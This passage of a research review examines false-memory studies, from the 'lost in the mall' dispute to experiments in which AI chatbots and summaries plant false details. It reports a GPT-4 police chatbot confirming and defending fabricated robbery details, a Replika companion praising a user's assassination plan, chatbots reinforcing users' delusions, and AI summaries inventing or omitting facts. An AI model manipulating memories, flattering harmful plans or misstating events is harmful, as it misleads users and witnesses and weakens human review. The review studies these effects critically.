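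The rate also varied with the procedure. It was 46.1% among the 89 people whose story included personal details such as a real teacher's name, who were told to imagine the event, and who did not see a doctored photograph of it. Among everyone else it was 26.3%. People were not randomly assigned to these combinations, and the studies differed in other ways, so the 20-point gap may not all be due to the three conditions. Some of the eight studies also included conditions meant to produce few false memories, so the overall rate of 30.4% is an average for these particular experiments and does not show how suggestible people are in general.

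Researchers who agree that suggestion can create such memories also argue about how to code participants' accounts. In 2015, Julia Shaw and Stephen Porter reported that 70% of the young adults they interviewed had developed rich false memories of committing a crime as adolescents. Wade, Garry and Pezdek challenged the result in *De-constructing Rich False Memories of Committing Crime*, and Shaw defended the coding in a reply.

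### The case that the rates are too high

The most persistent critics are the British psychologists Chris Brewin and Bernice Andrews. In their 2016 review, *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, they concluded that suggestion gave 47% of people in implantation studies some experience of recollecting the event, but only 15% were likely to have a full memory.

In *Misrepresentations and Flawed Logic About the Prevalence of False Memories*, Nash, Wade, Loftus and colleagues (2016) replied that the true figure is higher and that false memories become more common and more compelling with each interview. They also objected to treating any figure from these experiments as an upper limit. Scoboria and colleagues added that an average over such different conditions is a poor guide to any one of them. In *False Memories and Free Speech*, Andrews and Brewin answered that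 their 15% was close to the mega-analysis's own figure for its two strictest categories, which is 22% in the published version.

The argument became more specific because Murphy and colleagues shared the transcripts from their Irish replication with other researchers. In *Lost in the Mall?*, Andrews and Brewin checked the 43 accounts coded as false memories for six details of the suggested story: being about five, getting lost for a long time, crying, meeting an older woman, rejoining the family, and the particular shop. Nobody recalled all six, and on average people recalled fewer than two. Two of the 10 people with "full" memories and 19 of the 33 with "partial" ones did not recall being lost at all.

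About half of the 43 had really got lost on another occasion or been in a similar situation. In *People Likely Aren't as Susceptible to False Memories as Researchers Thought*, a 2025 Scientific American article, Andrews and Brewin wrote that these people clearly distinguished the real event from the suggested one. One said they did not really remember the suggested event, but that getting lost in the shop was "a regular occurrence". Others were unsure whether they remembered anything. Andrews and Brewin concluded that only five people, 4% of the sample, could reasonably be said to have a false memory.

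Kimberley Wade and others responded in *Still Lost in the Mall* (2025). They argue that because people reconstruct memories, a false memory should contain pieces of real experience, general knowledge and guesswork. They also say that even a low rate can matter in practice.

Both points are fair, but the first does not show that all 43 people had false memories. Someone who uses a real memory of getting lost to build the suggested event has a false memory, but someone who keeps the two apart does not. It is hard to see how a person can remember getting lost without recalling being lost, and removing those 21 people leaves 22, or 18% of the sample. The cut from 22 to five is more debatable, because few people could recall every detail of a real event from age five, and an honest person might well express uncertainty about one.

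Murphy and colleagues anticipated the complaint that the memories were thin, and showed extracts from the second interviews to 1,006 mock jurors. Jurors believed that the false event had happened 70% of the time when the participant claimed to remember it, and 58% of the time when the participant claimed neither to remember it nor to believe it had happened. Nobody had warned the jurors that some events were false, so their answers probably reflect a general willingness to believe people more than the richness of the memories.

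Much of this dispute is about definitions. Both sides accept the transcripts, and Murphy and colleagues acknowledged that one could argue for a rate closer to the 14% who said they remembered. The replication's rate could be 35% if a fragment counts as a memory, 18% if the memory must include being lost, 14% if the person must say they remember, 8% if they must recall most of the event, or 4% if the account must be confident and free of real experience. Even the defenders use the terms inconsistently. *Still Lost in the Mall* describes the 35% as people with false beliefs or memories, but the coders had counted only memories, and 66% claimed either.

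Szojka, Block and La Rooy (2025), in *Is It Time To Leave The Shopping Mall Behind*, draw a related distinction between false memories of entire events and flawed memories, which are memories of real events with wrong details. Nobody can tell which kind a given participant has without knowing what happened to that person at age five. The mall studies also cannot show whether their results apply to therapy, where the suggested event may be abuse and no parent vouches for it.

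### How far the results extend

The percentages alone do not show that details are easier to plant than whole events, because the studies measured false memories differently. The barn experiments counted a "yes" to one question as an error, whereas coders in the mall studies looked for signs of remembering in an interview. The amount of suggestion behind each result is better evidence. A single phrase in a questionnaire raised the share of people who reported a barn by about 15 percentage points. The mall studies used a personalized story that seemed to come from a relative and two interviews over several weeks, and only 14% of the people in the replication said they remembered the event.

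A few people reported a memory as soon as they read the booklet, so repetition may not be necessary. A relative's word may not be necessary either, since the mall studies did not test what happens without it. But these experiments give no reason to expect that a single false statement from a source of unknown reliability would often make people remember a whole event that never happened. Someone who hears a wrong detail about an event they did experience is much more like the people who reported the barn.

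## Chatbots that ask leading questions and confirm the answers

In Loftus's 1975 experiments, people answered leading questions on paper and got no feedback on their answers. A chatbot can ask the same kind of question and then tell people they answered correctly. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn et al., 2024) tested whether this confirmation produces more false memories than the question alone. Loftus was a co-author, and the others worked at the MIT Media Lab.

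### A robbery and a police chatbot

The researchers recruited 200 adults online and showed them a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security-camera video of an armed robbery at a shop. The participants thought the study was about the effects of watching footage of a crime. After the video, they played Pac-Man for a few minutes, and the researchers then randomly assigned 50 of them to each of four conditions.

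The control group answered no questions at this stage. The survey group answered 25 yes-or-no questions on an online form, five of which presupposed a false detail, as the barn question had. These details were that the robbers came by car, that one pulled a knife on a customer, that the cash went into a backpack, that one robber wore a brown hoodie and that one had a tattoo.

The other two groups typed their answers to what the researchers called an AI police chatbot. The scripted version asked the same 25 questions in turn and did not comment on the answers. The generative version also asked them, but it used OpenAI's language model GPT-4 to reply to the person's answers.

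For example, the chatbot asked whether there had been a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. When one participant said yes, the chatbot replied "Your answer is correct", said the camera had probably filmed the robbers' vehicle and possibly their faces, and praised the participant's attention to detail. The participant had agreed only that there was a camera, but the chatbot also confirmed the car.

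After another short break, all four groups answered 25 new questions about the video. Five were directly about the false details, such as whether the person had seen the robbers arrive by car. People answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely no" to "definitely yes", and the researchers counted any answer above the midpoint as a false memory, whether the person leaned slightly towards yes or was certain. A week later, 194 of the 200 people answered the same questions again.

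### False memories at once and a week later

These are the percentages of the five false details that people accepted, with the net effects worked out from them in percentage points:

| Condition | False memories at once (%) | False memories after a week (%) | Net effect at once | Net effect after a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 10.8 | 20.4 | – | – |
| Survey | 21.6 | 29.2 | 10.8 | 8.8 |
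| Scripted chatbot | 26.8 | 28.4 | 16.0 | 8.0 |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4 | 36.8 | 25.6 | 16.4 |

On the immediate test, all three kinds of questioning produced significantly more false memories than no questioning. The generative chatbot produced significantly more than the survey or the scripted chatbot, as the researchers had predicted in their preregistration. The survey and the scripted chatbot did not differ significantly, so there is no clear sign that people are more suggestible merely because a chatbot asks the question.

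Chan and colleagues sometimes describe the 36.4% as the share of users whom the chatbot misled. It is the average share of the five details that each person accepted, or 1.82 out of five. The MIT Media Lab's project page correctly describes it as a share of responses. The share of people in the generative chatbot group with at least one false memory must be much higher, at least two-thirds based on the average and spread of the scores. In the control group, it was at most 54%, because the 50 members gave 27 false answers in total.

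The generative chatbot group's raw rate of false memories remained constant over the week, as the researchers say, but the control group's rate nearly doubled. The net effect, which is the difference between the two rates, therefore fell by more than a third, from 25.6 to 16.4 percentage points. The researchers did not test whether this fall was statistically significant. After a week, only the generative chatbot group still differed significantly from the control group. Its rate was 7.6 points higher than the survey group's and 8.4 points higher than the scripted chatbot group's, but these differences were no longer statistically significant. With about 49 people in each group, the 16.4-point net effect has a margin of error of roughly nine points either way.

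The control group got worse partly because of forgetting, since people who remember less of a video have to guess more. The test itself may also have contributed. On the first day, the researchers asked the control group whether they had seen a car, a knife and a tattoo, and in a 1975 experiment, people who had answered direct questions about absent things reported them slightly more often a week later. However, the survey group had already encountered the false details before the first test, and its rate still rose from 21.6% to 29.2%, which fits forgetting better.

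The chatbot groups' false memory rates did not rise over the week. Chan and colleagues suggest this is because engaging conversations plant false memories more firmly. Another possibility is that the chatbot had already persuaded most of the people it could. Both explanations predict stable rates, and a week is too short to tell them apart.

After a week, people in the survey group accepted 29.2% of the false details, exactly the average in Loftus's 1975 experiment with the school bus and the barn. Chan and colleagues take this as support for the older finding. But their survey group exceeded its control group by 8.8 points, compared with 20.8 in Loftus's experiment, because far fewer people in her control group made the errors without having been misled. The robbery control group had answered direct questions a week earlier, so a fairer baseline for Loftus's effect is the group she had asked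 directly about the absent things. Against that baseline, her effect was 13.6 points, which is still larger.

### Confidence in the false memories

The researchers scored confidence by how far an answer lay above the midpoint of the scale, so a false memory scored 1, 2 or 3, and no false memory scored 0. On the first day, the average was 1.02 for the generative chatbot, 0.84 for the survey, 0.81 for the scripted chatbot and 0.48 for the control group. All three kinds of questioning differed significantly from the control group but not from each other.

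A week later, the average was 1.12 for the generative chatbot, 0.79 for the scripted chatbot, 0.78 for the survey and 0.68 for the control group. The generative chatbot's average was still significantly higher than the control group's and was now also significantly higher than the scripted chatbot's, but its difference from the survey's was not quite significant (P = 0.054). The survey and scripted chatbot groups no longer differed significantly from the control group.

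These scores combine how many people had a false memory with how certain they were of it. Since every false memory scores at least 1, an average of 0.48 is possible only because many people had no false memory and scored 0. If a chatbot gives more people a false memory, the group's average goes up, even if those people are no more certain than others who have one. The generative chatbot may well have made people more certain, but the size of that effect is unclear.

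Average confidence in true memories was between 2.1 and 2.3 in every group on the first day, with no significant differences between groups. It fell slightly over the week. The questioning therefore did not make people more confident in everything they remembered.

### What the generative chatbot did differently

The experiment does not establish that generative AI is better at distorting memory than a form, because the generative chatbot differed from the scripted one in several ways at once. It confirmed answers, repeated the false detail, invented further details to go with it and praised the witness. A script could have done most of this by sending everyone who said yes the same paragraph about the car. Because no group got such a script, the experiment can't show how much of the 9.6-point gap between the two chatbots on the first day came from the language model's ability to tailor its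 replies.

The chatbot also disagreed with some answers. The researchers had instructed GPT-4 to call an answer "in line with the evidence" if it matched either the truth or the false detail, and otherwise to use phrases such as "not consistent with what most people said". In one interview, it asked about "the robber with the tattoo", and the participant wrote that they were not sure there was a tattoo. The chatbot replied that this did not match its records, but that a tattoo would have been easy to miss and few people had noticed it. On the later test, the participant said they had seen a tattoo.

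This participant had noticed the discrepancy, but the chatbot gave them a reason to discount it. A printed form cannot do that because it cannot detect a reader's doubts.

The chatbot in this experiment followed instructions to defend a false version of events, whether or not the witness accepted it. Chan and colleagues call sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with users instead of telling them the truth, a critical factor in the result, but a sycophantic chatbot would have agreed with the doubting witness that there was no tattoo. The experiment is therefore good evidence about the effects of this tactic, but little evidence about how often chatbots would use it without instructions.

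Participants who later said "yes" about the tattoo may not have remembered one, either. A police chatbot had just told them that official records showed a tattoo, and they may have decided to believe it. The researchers asked people what they had seen, but didn't ask afterwards where they had got the detail or whether they could picture it. An apparent police interviewer with access to the evidence probably puts more pressure on people to comply than the supposed co-witnesses did in the replication by Wiechert and colleagues.

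The experiment also had no group that answered neutral questions. The control group skipped the interview, so its members probably took the first test sooner after the video than people who had spent 10 to 20 minutes answering questions. A neutral interview might have helped people remember. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory* (Dando and Adam, 2025), 90 people acted as witnesses. Ten minutes after the event, one group answered a series of straightforward questions from a chatbot, another answered similar questions from a person, and a third answered none. A week later, a human interviewer questioned all of them in depth.

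People who had talked to the chatbot then recalled 56.7 of 111 possible details correctly, compared with 52.5 for those who had talked to a person and 38.2 for those who had answered no early questions. The chatbot group made about as many errors as the group with no early questions (6.6 and 6.0). A chatbot interview can therefore improve people's memory of an event, and the harm in the robbery experiment came from what the chatbot asked and how it replied.

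Chan and colleagues also tested which people were most affected. They had predicted that age, gender and education would matter, but none had a significant effect. People with more false memories tended to have less experience with chatbots, more experience with AI in general and more interest in crime investigations. However, only these three results out of 17 were significant, and chance alone would produce about one. The opposite results for chatbot and AI experience, which are closely related, could also come from putting both in the same statistical model. People who found the AI more trustworthy did not have significantly more false memories.

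No other group seems to have published a replication. The MIT Media Lab lists two further experiments by mostly the same researchers, one on AI-edited images and one on chatbots that insert false statements into a discussion, but neither repeats the police interview.

### What human interviewers and witnesses do to each other

Studies of human interviewers suggest that confirming an answer affects memory separately from the leading question itself. In *Interviewing Witnesses* (2001), Maria Zaragoza and colleagues showed people a film and pressed them to answer questions about things that had not happened in it, which forced them to invent answers. The interviewer told them that some invented answers were correct and responded neutrally to others. Confirmation made people more likely to later remember their inventions as part of the film, and more confident about them. Other research has found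 that feedback also changes how witnesses rate their own experience of an event.

In that study, people had made up the false details themselves and had reason to know at the time that they were guessing. Mistaking a reluctant guess for something they saw seems harder than going along with a passing mention of a car. Confirmation still strengthened the guesses, so it probably partly explains why the generative chatbot induced more false memories than the scripted one.

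In The Atlantic's *Chatbots Are Primed to Warp Reality*, Loftus describes slipping a falsehood into a seemingly unrelated question as one of the most powerful ways to manipulate memory, whether a person or an AI does it. The robbery experiment had no human interviewer, so it cannot show which of the two is better at it. A police officer who asked the same loaded questions and gave the same replies might have misled people just as often.

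The closest direct comparison is *Unavoidable Social Contagion of False Memory From Robots to Humans* (Huang, Cheng and Rajaram, 2023), a study of a social robot that gave people wrong information before a memory test. According to Chan and colleagues, 77% of the false words the robot supplied appeared as errors in people's memories, and its influence was comparable to a human's. However, the words were emotionally neutral, and the robot was not an interviewer.

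Witnesses also mislead each other without meaning to. Gabbert, Memon and Allan (2003), in *Memory conformity*, showed the two people in each pair different versions of a crime video, each containing some items that the other did not. The participants believed they had watched the same video. Some pairs discussed the event before each person took a recall test alone. Of those who had discussed it, 71% reported items they had learned of only from their partner. Adults aged 60 to 80 were no more susceptible than those aged 18 to 30.

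This 71% is a share of people and the chatbot's 36.4% is a share of answers, so the two can't be compared directly. The comparable figure for the generative chatbot is the share of people with at least one false memory, which was at least two-thirds. Even that comparison is loose, because Gabbert's witnesses had to bring up the false item themselves in a recall test, whereas the robbery witnesses only had to agree when a question mentioned it.

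Discussion between witnesses can also make testimony more accurate. *Recounting a Common Experience* describes studies in which investigators interviewed two witnesses together and the witnesses removed some of each other's errors. This works when both people saw the event and are willing to disagree. The police chatbot disagreed with people, but it had instructions to defend the five false details, so its corrections made their answers worse.

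People conform more when their partner seems confident or expert and when disagreeing would be awkward. A chatbot that speaks for the police and cites records seems very expert, but contradicting it is probably less embarrassing than contradicting an officer, which would reduce the chatbot's influence. Nobody has measured the net effect. Researchers have studied co-witness discussion online, as in *Online misinformation can distort witnesses’ memories*, and a typed exchange between two people would be a much better comparison for a chatbot than a meeting in a laboratory.

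### Agreement over longer conversations

The robbery interview lasted 20 minutes at most, and the researchers chose the false details. People who talk to a chatbot for months supply most of the material themselves, and the chatbot usually has no way to check it. In *Hallucinating with AI*, Osler (2025) argues that users and chatbots can then build false beliefs, memories and life stories together.

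Osler, a philosopher at the University of Exeter, starts from the idea that thinking and remembering can happen partly outside the head. In the standard example, a man called Otto has Alzheimer's disease and relies on a notebook to remember where a museum is. Some philosophers consider the notebook part of Otto's memory. Osler replaces the notebook with a chatbot that keeps records of its past conversations with Otto. He asks it to remind him of his favourite places in New York, and it lists a "Yankee Museum for Contemporary Art" that does not exist. If the chatbot also shows him a generated picture of himself there, he might come to remember a visit.

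In the examples of Otto's museum and the robbers' car, the chatbot introduces the falsehood. Osler is more interested in falsehoods that come from the user. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail climbed into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had told Sarai, his companion on the chatbot app Replika, that he was an assassin, and it had replied that it was impressed. When he described his plan, Sarai called it "very wise", whereas a friend might have asked questions or looked alarmed.

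Osler argues that in such cases a chatbot stores and develops ideas, as a notebook would, and also seems to be another person who agrees with them. People often check whether something is real by asking someone else, for example whether they also hear a ringing noise. Couples who recall an event together can correct each other's mistakes, but if both have the same false memory, talking about it can make them surer of it. A chatbot that accepts a user's account of an argument or a break-up can give similar reassurance, although its only information about the event is what the user has told it.

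This is a plausible account of how agreement could entrench an error, but Osler supports it with an argument and a set of cases, not an experiment. A psychiatric assessment found that Chail was suffering from psychosis, and nobody can know whether he would have gone to Windsor without the chatbot. Osler calls it speculative to suggest that Sarai helped turn the delusion into action. Chail's conversations were also about who he was and what he should do, and involved no event whose details anyone could check against his memory.

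In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) looked for mutual influence between chatbots and users in real conversations. They analysed 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. Many of the 19 belonged to a support group for people who feel that chatbots have harmed them. A language model labelled whether each message endorsed a delusion. By its labels, the chatbots did so in 28.6% of their messages and the users in 15.3% of theirs.

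The researchers wanted to know whether the chatbots influenced the users or merely echoed them. The idea of mutual influence comes from Dohnány and colleagues, who, according to *Characterizing the spiral*, had demonstrated it in a simulation. Mehta and colleagues built a statistical model in which every delusional message raises the chance of further ones, by an amount that fades with each turn. They estimated the effect separately for each direction of influence:

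| Influence | Initial strength | Turns until it halves | Average accumulated influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

The strengths are in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that a message endorses a delusion. If an influence starts at *β* and halves every *h* turns, its strength after *t* turns is *β* × (½)^(*t*/*h*). A user's delusional message has a very strong effect on the chatbot's next reply, but its influence falls from 5.68 to about 0.28 after two turns. The chatbot's influence on the user falls from 1.25 to about 0.23 over the same period, and is stronger than the user's influence on the chatbot from the third turn on.

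The model fitted the data significantly worse when the researchers removed the chatbot's influence on the user. With so many messages, even a weak influence would be statistically significant, so the size of the influence is more informative. The average effect of 0.38 multiplies the odds of a delusional message by about 1.5. For a typical user in the model, this would raise the chance from about 5% to 7%. The effect was larger at some points in the conversations, and for 14% of user messages it multiplied the odds by more than 2.7.

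This is evidence that delusional messages from the chatbot tend to precede delusional messages from the user, even after allowing for what the user had said before. It does not prove that the chatbot's messages caused the user's, because a change of topic could affect both. Mehta and colleagues point out that an experiment that tried to induce delusions would be unethical. The labels are also imperfect. When the language model marked a user's message as delusional, a majority of human raters agreed only about two-thirds of the time. All 19 people had had serious problems with chatbots, so the results may not apply to ordinary users.

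Both works concern beliefs more than tested memories. Many users in the chat logs believed that their chatbot was sentient or that they had made a scientific discovery. Someone can hold such a belief without misremembering any event, and the labels are based only on what people wrote.

The strongest influence in the table is that of chatbots on their own later messages, which could still affect users' memories. If a chatbot mentions a car that wasn't there and then keeps mentioning it, the user encounters the false detail many times. Chan and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mitchell and Zaragoza in which repeated suggestions made people more likely to remember seeing the suggested details. The chat logs cannot show whether this happens in long conversations with chatbots, because they contain no independent record of the events people discussed.

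## False details in AI summaries and discussions

The robbery experiment had no group that talked to an honest chatbot. Several of the same researchers, including Loftus, added such a group in a later experiment, reported in *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok et al., 2025). That experiment also compared a conversation with a written summary, to see whether the same kind of falsehood does more harm when people discuss it than when they read it.

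### Rumours in a discussion

The 180 participants each read one of three articles, on elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in the United Kingdom. After a short unrelated task, the researchers randomly assigned 36 of them to each of five conditions. The control group received no post-event information. Two groups read an AI-written summary of the article, and two discussed the article with a chatbot that ran on the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. In each pair, one group received only facts from the article, and the other also received false points.

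Everyone then answered 15 questions about whether specific points had appeared in the article. Ten were about real key points and five were about false ones. People could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure", and they rated their confidence in each answer.

The misleading chatbot could be indirect. The blog post *Still Using Gemini to Read Papers?* quotes an example from a discussion of the shoplifting article. When the participant mentioned regulation, the chatbot responded by bringing up rumours that government security grants for small shops were really a pretext for funding surveillance. It then asked what the participant thought about the balance between security and privacy.

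A question like that directs the participant's attention to their own opinion and away from whether the rumour is true. The blog post's further conclusion, that anyone who starts thinking about the question has already accepted the rumour, is too strong. Unlike Loftus's question about the barn, this one does not presuppose the false detail, and a person can weigh security against privacy without believing anything about the grants.

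In this example, the chatbot also didn't claim that the rumour came from the article. A participant who later answered "yes" must have either guessed or confused the conversation with the article (a source-monitoring error). The test did little to prevent that confusion because it had no option for a point raised only in the conversation. When Lindsay and Johnson gave people a full choice of sources in 1989, the errors disappeared.

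### What people remembered of the articles

People who had talked to the misleading chatbot reported the most false points of any group and the fewest true ones. According to the blog post, they had 2.92 times as many false memories as the control group. This is similar to the ratio in the robbery experiment, where the generative chatbot produced 3.4 times as many as its control group on the first day. However, the net effect also depends on how many false points the control group accepted. If it had accepted 10% of them, a ratio of 2.92 would mean a net effect of 19 percentage points, and if it had accepted 20%, the net effect would be 38 points.

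The result for the misleading summary is less clear. Pataranutaporn and colleagues say in their abstract that the summary increased false memories and that the misleading chatbot led to significantly higher rates. Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, reports that the summary's increase was small enough to be due to chance. This is weak evidence that the summary is safe, because each group had only 36 people. Comparing two groups of this size gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is at least about two-thirds of a standard deviation, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

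People who used the misleading chatbot were also less confident in their true memories than people who had the honest summary or the honest chatbot. Part of this difference may come from the honest conditions, since reviewing an article's real points should make people surer of them. The robbery experiment found no such difference. Its chatbot told witnesses that their answers were correct, whereas this one raised rumours and asked for opinions, which may have left people unsure what they had read. If so, a misleading conversation can make someone doubt the true parts of a memory as well as accept false ones.

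According to the blog post, people with more education were slightly more susceptible, possibly because they engage more deeply in a discussion. The robbery experiment found no significant effect of education, and neither experiment was large enough to determine whether education affects susceptibility.

People took the test in the same session, while the article and the conversation were still fresh, so it is hard to say whether the effect would be larger or smaller after a week. The false points might fade, as part of the net effect did in the robbery experiment, or people might forget the article faster and have less to compare them with. Hedrih also notes that the articles had little personal importance for participants, and that people outside a laboratory usually have several sources and can check the points that matter to them. For example, someone who discusses their own tenancy agreement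 with a chatbot has more reason to read the original carefully, and can go back to it.

### Why a discussion might do more

The summary did not mislead people more than the chatbot did, even though it was more like the article. Both the summary and the article were continuous prose on the same subject, while a chat looks quite different. If people confuse two sources mainly because the sources are alike, that difference should have protected the people who used the chatbot, as it largely did in Lindsay's 1990 experiment. Something about the discussion must have outweighed it.

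The most likely reason discussions mislead people more than summaries is that they require more thought. A reader can pass over a sentence about surveillance, but a participant who has to reply must think about it, perhaps picturing cameras in a corner shop. This fits Zaragoza and Lane's finding that false details in questions misled people more often than false details in a text.

Another possibility is that people trust a chatbot more when it is conversational. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), an article for Penn State University, describes a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar that found this. A more conversational chatbot made people less likely to think of machines as lacking human intuition and judgement, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". Sundar explains that a reply to one's own question seems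 tailored. The chatbot tailored the rumour about the security grants in this way by introducing it as a response to the participant's remark about regulation.

Liao and Sundar studied trust, however, which may not be what changes memory. In the robbery experiment, people who found the AI more trustworthy did not have significantly more false memories, though general attitudes to AI are a poor measure of how much someone trusts a particular chatbot during a conversation.

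A chatbot may repeat a falsehood more often than a summary does, or spend longer on it. To test whether the text or the act of discussing it causes the false memories, an experimenter could show some people the transcript of another person's discussion, so that they read the same words without replying. If they remembered as many false points as the people who took part, the cause would be the text rather than the act of discussing it.

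### A wrong road sign in an AI summary

A larger experiment is strong evidence that people can pick up a false detail from a summary. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) tested summaries of an event that people had watched, using a design very close to that of the 1978 traffic-sign experiment.

Participants watched a 25-second animated clip made with the game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A red car approaches a junction, turns right and hits a pedestrian, who falls, gets up and walks over to the driver. The junction had a stop sign in half of the clips and a yield sign in the other half. Between 24 and 48 hours later, participants read a summary of the clip and then answered 12 two-choice questions about the clip itself, including one about which sign the car had approached.

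According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), the researchers introduced the false detail themselves, editing AI-written summaries so that some participants read about the sign they had seen and others about the wrong one. Khusainov (2026) reports in *Ошибочные резюме ИИ могут искажать воспоминания о событиях*, an article for the Russian site Medical Insider, that they started from one of the better summaries ChatGPT had produced. The researchers told some participants that an AI had written the text and others that a professional transcriber had.

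News reports give the sample size as either 331 or 328, and both figures are correct. Of the 360 American adults who started, 331 completed both sessions, and the researchers analysed the answers of the 328 who also passed the attention checks.

Among people who read an accurate summary, 83.6% chose the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those who read a misleading one. With about 164 people in each group, the 38.8-point gap has a margin of error of roughly ten points, so chance cannot explain it. In a group that size, 44.8% is not reliably different from 50%, although SmarterArticles describes it as worse than a coin toss.

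### The missing neutral group

Khusainov describes an experiment with four groups, one for each combination of an accurate or misleading text with an AI or human label. No group went without a summary or read one that left out the sign, so the 38.8-point gap combines help from the right sign with harm from the wrong one and is not a net effect. The same is true of the 34-point gap in the 1978 experiment.

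The net effect can still be estimated roughly by assuming that the summary influences only people who do not remember the sign, and that the right and wrong signs are equally persuasive. Suppose that out of 100 people, 28 remember the sign, 39 take it from the summary and 33 guess. After an accurate summary, the first two groups and about half of the guessers are right (28 + 39 + 16.5 = 83.5). After a misleading summary, only those who remember and about half of the guessers are right (28 + 16.5 = 44.5). These totals almost exactly match the observed scores. Without any summary, the 72 people who do not remember would guess, and half of them would be right, for a total of 28 + 36 = 64.

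On these assumptions, a misleading summary lowers accuracy by about 19 points, from about 64% to 45%, and an accurate summary raises it by the same amount. The wrong sign in 1978 had a similar net effect of 20 points, and the shares of people who remember the original detail and who adopt the false one are nearly the same in both cases.

The true figure could be higher. Some people may remember the sign but still go along with the summary, or lose access to their memory after reading it. If so, more than 28% remembered the sign at first, and a neutral group would score above 64%. In 1978, harm made up about three-quarters of the gap between the right and wrong signs. The same proportion here would give a net effect of about 29 points.

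The timing probably strengthened the effect of the false detail. Participants read the summary a day or two after the clip and just before the test, and the 1978 researchers found that wrong information has a larger effect when it arrives late. In *Slip Through the Chat*, people read the misleading summary within minutes of the article, and they could answer "unsure". These differences and the small groups may explain why the misleading summary had such a weak effect in that study. Sim and colleagues did not test people again, so their experiment cannot show how long the error lasts.

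### Whether the summary replaced a memory

SmarterArticles concludes that a wrong summary "can overwrite" a person's memory. It supports this by pointing out that people remembered other details well, with 96.6% correctly saying that the scene took place in daylight, which the summary did not mention. People averaged 91.4% correct across the 11 questions other than the one about the sign.

These figures show that people remembered some of the clip, but not that they remembered the sign before they read the summary. Anyone who can picture the scene can easily say whether it was day or night, but viewers may never notice a small object like a road sign. The estimate that only 28% remembered the sign is consistent with this. For many of the others, the summary may have supplied a detail they didn't remember.

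The question about the sign also lets people choose only between the right sign and the false one, a kind of test that McCloskey and Zaragoza criticised in 1985. The experiment therefore shows that a summary can change what people report about an event, but not how often it changes what they remember.

### The effect of an AI label

Telling people that an AI had written the summary made little difference. Khusainov reports that, after a misleading summary, 46.3% of those who believed an AI had written it chose the right sign, compared with 43.4% of those who believed a person had. This difference was not statistically significant.

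Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) interprets this as the label giving "zero cognitive defense". But with only about 80 misled people under each label, the 2.9-point difference has a margin of error of about 15 points, so a label could have raised accuracy by as much as 18 points or lowered it by as much as 12. The experiment rules out the possibility that an AI label removes the effect, but not that it offers modest protection.

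The researchers also found no significant link between how strongly the misleading text affected people and how much they trusted AI or how often they used chatbots. Khusainov rightly warns that this does not prove attitudes to AI never matter, but the finding does match the result for trust in the robbery experiment. Both the label and the attitudes might have little effect because a person who does not remember the sign has to get the answer from somewhere, and even a sceptical reader may prefer a doubtful source to none. The label also told people only who had written the text, which gave them no reason to suspect the sign in particular.

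### Twenty AI summaries of one accident

In a separate part of the study, Sim and colleagues measured how often AI summaries contain errors. They had ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each summarise both clips five times, for a total of 20 summaries. The prompt asked for at least 300 words of factual, neutral description without speculation or invented facts. The researchers checked the summaries against a list of 19 central details of the event that they had drawn up in advance.

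Every summary contained mistakes, between seven and 21 of them. These are the numbers of summaries with each kind of problem, worked out from the percentages that SmarterArticles reports:

| Problem | Summaries affected, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| No mention that the car hit the pedestrian | 19 |
| Inaccuracy about something non-critical | 18 |
| Inaccuracy about something critical | 13 |
| Added material that was not in the clip | 12 |

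On average, the summaries left out 51.6% of the central details, or about ten of the 19. One stated that the pedestrian had moved slightly but not entered the road. Others added vehicles and pedestrians, described erratic driving, got the direction of travel wrong or assigned people intentions that nobody could have inferred from the clip.

These figures describe two models in a September 2026 paper, and they are not error rates for AI summaries in general or for later models. The two clips are almost identical apart from the sign, so the 20 summaries are effectively repeated attempts by two models, with one prompt, to summarize a single event. If both models had trouble with this particular collision, repeating the request would keep producing the same omission. The researchers name the single prompt and the small number of summaries as limitations. Summarizing an animated clip with no commentary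 is also a different task from summarizing a meeting transcript, the source of many AI summaries, because a transcript is already in words.

The most common serious failure in the audit was leaving something out, above all the collision, whereas the summary in the memory experiment contradicted a small detail. Nobody tested whether people who read a summary without the collision would forget that there had been one. Most of them would probably notice the omission, because the collision was the main event in a 25-second clip. The wrong sign is dangerous because few people remember the original sign well enough to detect the discrepancy.

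SmarterArticles argues that the audit showed errors "of exactly this kind" to be routine. That is partly right, because 13 of the 20 summaries misstated something critical, and a wrong road sign would count as a critical error. But the number of errors an AI makes doesn't determine how many readers will absorb, because that depends on how many concern things they hardly noticed, which neither part of the study measured.

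### The person who checks the summary

Organisations that use AI for serious work often rely on a "human in the loop", who reviews and corrects the output before anyone acts on it. Police officers in several American states already file reports that software has drafted from body-camera audio, and the officer who was there is supposed to catch the errors. Sim and colleagues conclude that this safeguard can fail because the errors can distort the reviewer's memory.

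Their participants, however, read the summary and then answered questions about the clip without being asked to look for mistakes or mark anything that seemed wrong. People looking for errors may read more slowly and compare each statement with what they remember. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) tested various safeguards with an AI-written police report.

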